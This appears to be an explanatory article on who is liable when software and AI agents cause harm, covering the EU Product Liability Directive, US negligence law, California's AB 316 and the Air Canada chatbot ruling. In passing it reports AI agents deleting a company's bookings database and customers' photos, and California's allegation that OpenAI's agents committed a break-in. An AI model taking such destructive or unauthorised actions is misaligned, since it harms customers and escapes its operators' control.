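| Money, because the app charged twice for a subscription | No, because the loss is purely financial | A refund under the contract |
| Privacy, because the app showed a home address to a stranger | No, because privacy infringements don't count by themselves | Data protection law |

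Physical property is better protected than data. If faulty software ruined a laptop that the photographer used for both work and family life, the laptop would be covered, but any files used for work would not. There may also be no material loss if the customer can retrieve the data for free, so a company that can restore its customers' photos from a backup avoids much of the claim.

A business can't use the directive to claim for a lost database, because the directive compensates only natural persons, and even for them it excludes data used for professional purposes. If PocketOS had been a European company, neither it nor the car rental firms could have used the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding the bookings. A traveller who had to pay for a taxi because their booking had vanished couldn't have used it either, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

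### When and where the directive applies

The directive applies to products that go on the market, or into commercial use for the first time, after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May from 9 December in the original text. An app that went on sale in 2024 stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product. Januschewsky notes that lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under those rules.

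Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve other countries as having drafts. It found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the law was published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

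In a country that misses the deadline, customers can't sue a company directly under the directive, because EU directives don't by themselves impose duties on private parties. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who loses out may be able to claim against the state. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the new law's effect on faulty apps to become clear only when courts start deciding cases, even where the law is ready.

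### Negligence in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and its courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Customers without a useful contract claim often have to rely on negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* sets out the state's basic rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

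In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for reasonable care, under which a precaution is reasonable to expect if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose one change in 500 contains a fault that would cost customers $200,000, and an engineer would catch half of these faults by spending an hour, at a cost of $100, reading each change. Reading a change then prevents an expected loss of $200, so skipping it looks careless. If tests had already removed 80% of the faults, reading would prevent only $40 of expected loss, and skipping it would look reasonable.

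Courts rarely have numbers like these, and they don't have to use Hand's formula. But the formula suggests that the law won't automatically require line-by-line reading or accept tests as a substitute. Following common practice isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 case, Hand and his fellow judges held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had radios at the time. A company that lets its agents work unsupervised could lose a case even if most of its competitors do the same.

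American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, even against a careless company, though there are exceptions, such as some special relationships between the parties. One reason is that a single outage could otherwise produce claims from thousands of businesses with only a distant connection to it. Another is that businesses can divide financial risks by contract. Contracts work reasonably well for companies that can negotiate, but they do little for a customer's customer, who has no contract with the toolmaker. Courts differ on whether deleted data counts as damaged property, which could decide the photo customers' case.

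California takes a broader view of developers' responsibility in its lawsuit against OpenAI. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state claims that a break-in by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On this theory, a developer can be responsible for an action nobody ordered if it should have expected something like it. These are still allegations. OpenAI was also running the agents itself, so a win for the state wouldn't establish that a toolmaker is liable for code that a customer's engineer approved.

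### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) stops companies from using an agent's autonomy as a defense. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

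Neither the photo company nor the toolmaker could therefore defend itself in a Californian court by claiming that the agent had acted on its own. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The photo company may blame the agent's design, and the toolmaker may reply that the photo company should have tested the feature. The customer still has to prove the rest of the claim, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new right to compensation.

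Hosting companies may fall outside the ban. When a customer's agent sends a deletion request to a host like Railway, the host hasn't necessarily developed, modified or used the agent. It could probably still argue in court that the customer's AI acted on its own, but it would also have to explain why its system carried out the request.

A court can reject the defence that an AI acted on its own, even if no special law rules that defence out. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger who had followed wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned bad advice rather than bad code, and the decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a judge could easily apply the same reasoning to an agent that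 deletes photos.

### Whether review records help

A company accused of negligence can use a record of its checks as evidence that it was careful. The record might include the tests that ran, the name of the engineer who read the diff, and the changes that engineer rejected. The rejections may be the most persuasive part because they suggest that the engineer actually read the diff. In a dispute with the toolmaker, the same record could show that the company did the evaluation that OpenAI's terms require.

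Records can also help the other side. A log showing that an engineer approved 40 prompts in three minutes would be good evidence of carelessness, and so would an unanswered warning from an AI reviewer. It is uncertain how much weight a judge would give such records. AB 316 is less than a year old and the EU directive does not yet apply to any product, so courts have had little time to decide cases under either.

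Under the directive, a perfect review record is no defence to the claim itself, because the customer doesn't have to prove carelessness. The record may still help the company rebut a presumption, or show which component failed when it tries to recover money from another manufacturer. Failing to produce evidence could be worse than producing imperfect evidence, because a court presumes a defect when a company doesn't disclose what it has been ordered to. Reed Smith advises companies to find out now where they keep their records of design, testing and updates, and how quickly they could collect and explain them. Customers generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and claims can arise up to ten years after the product went on the market. A company that wants to rely on its review records would therefore have to keep them for about ten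 years.
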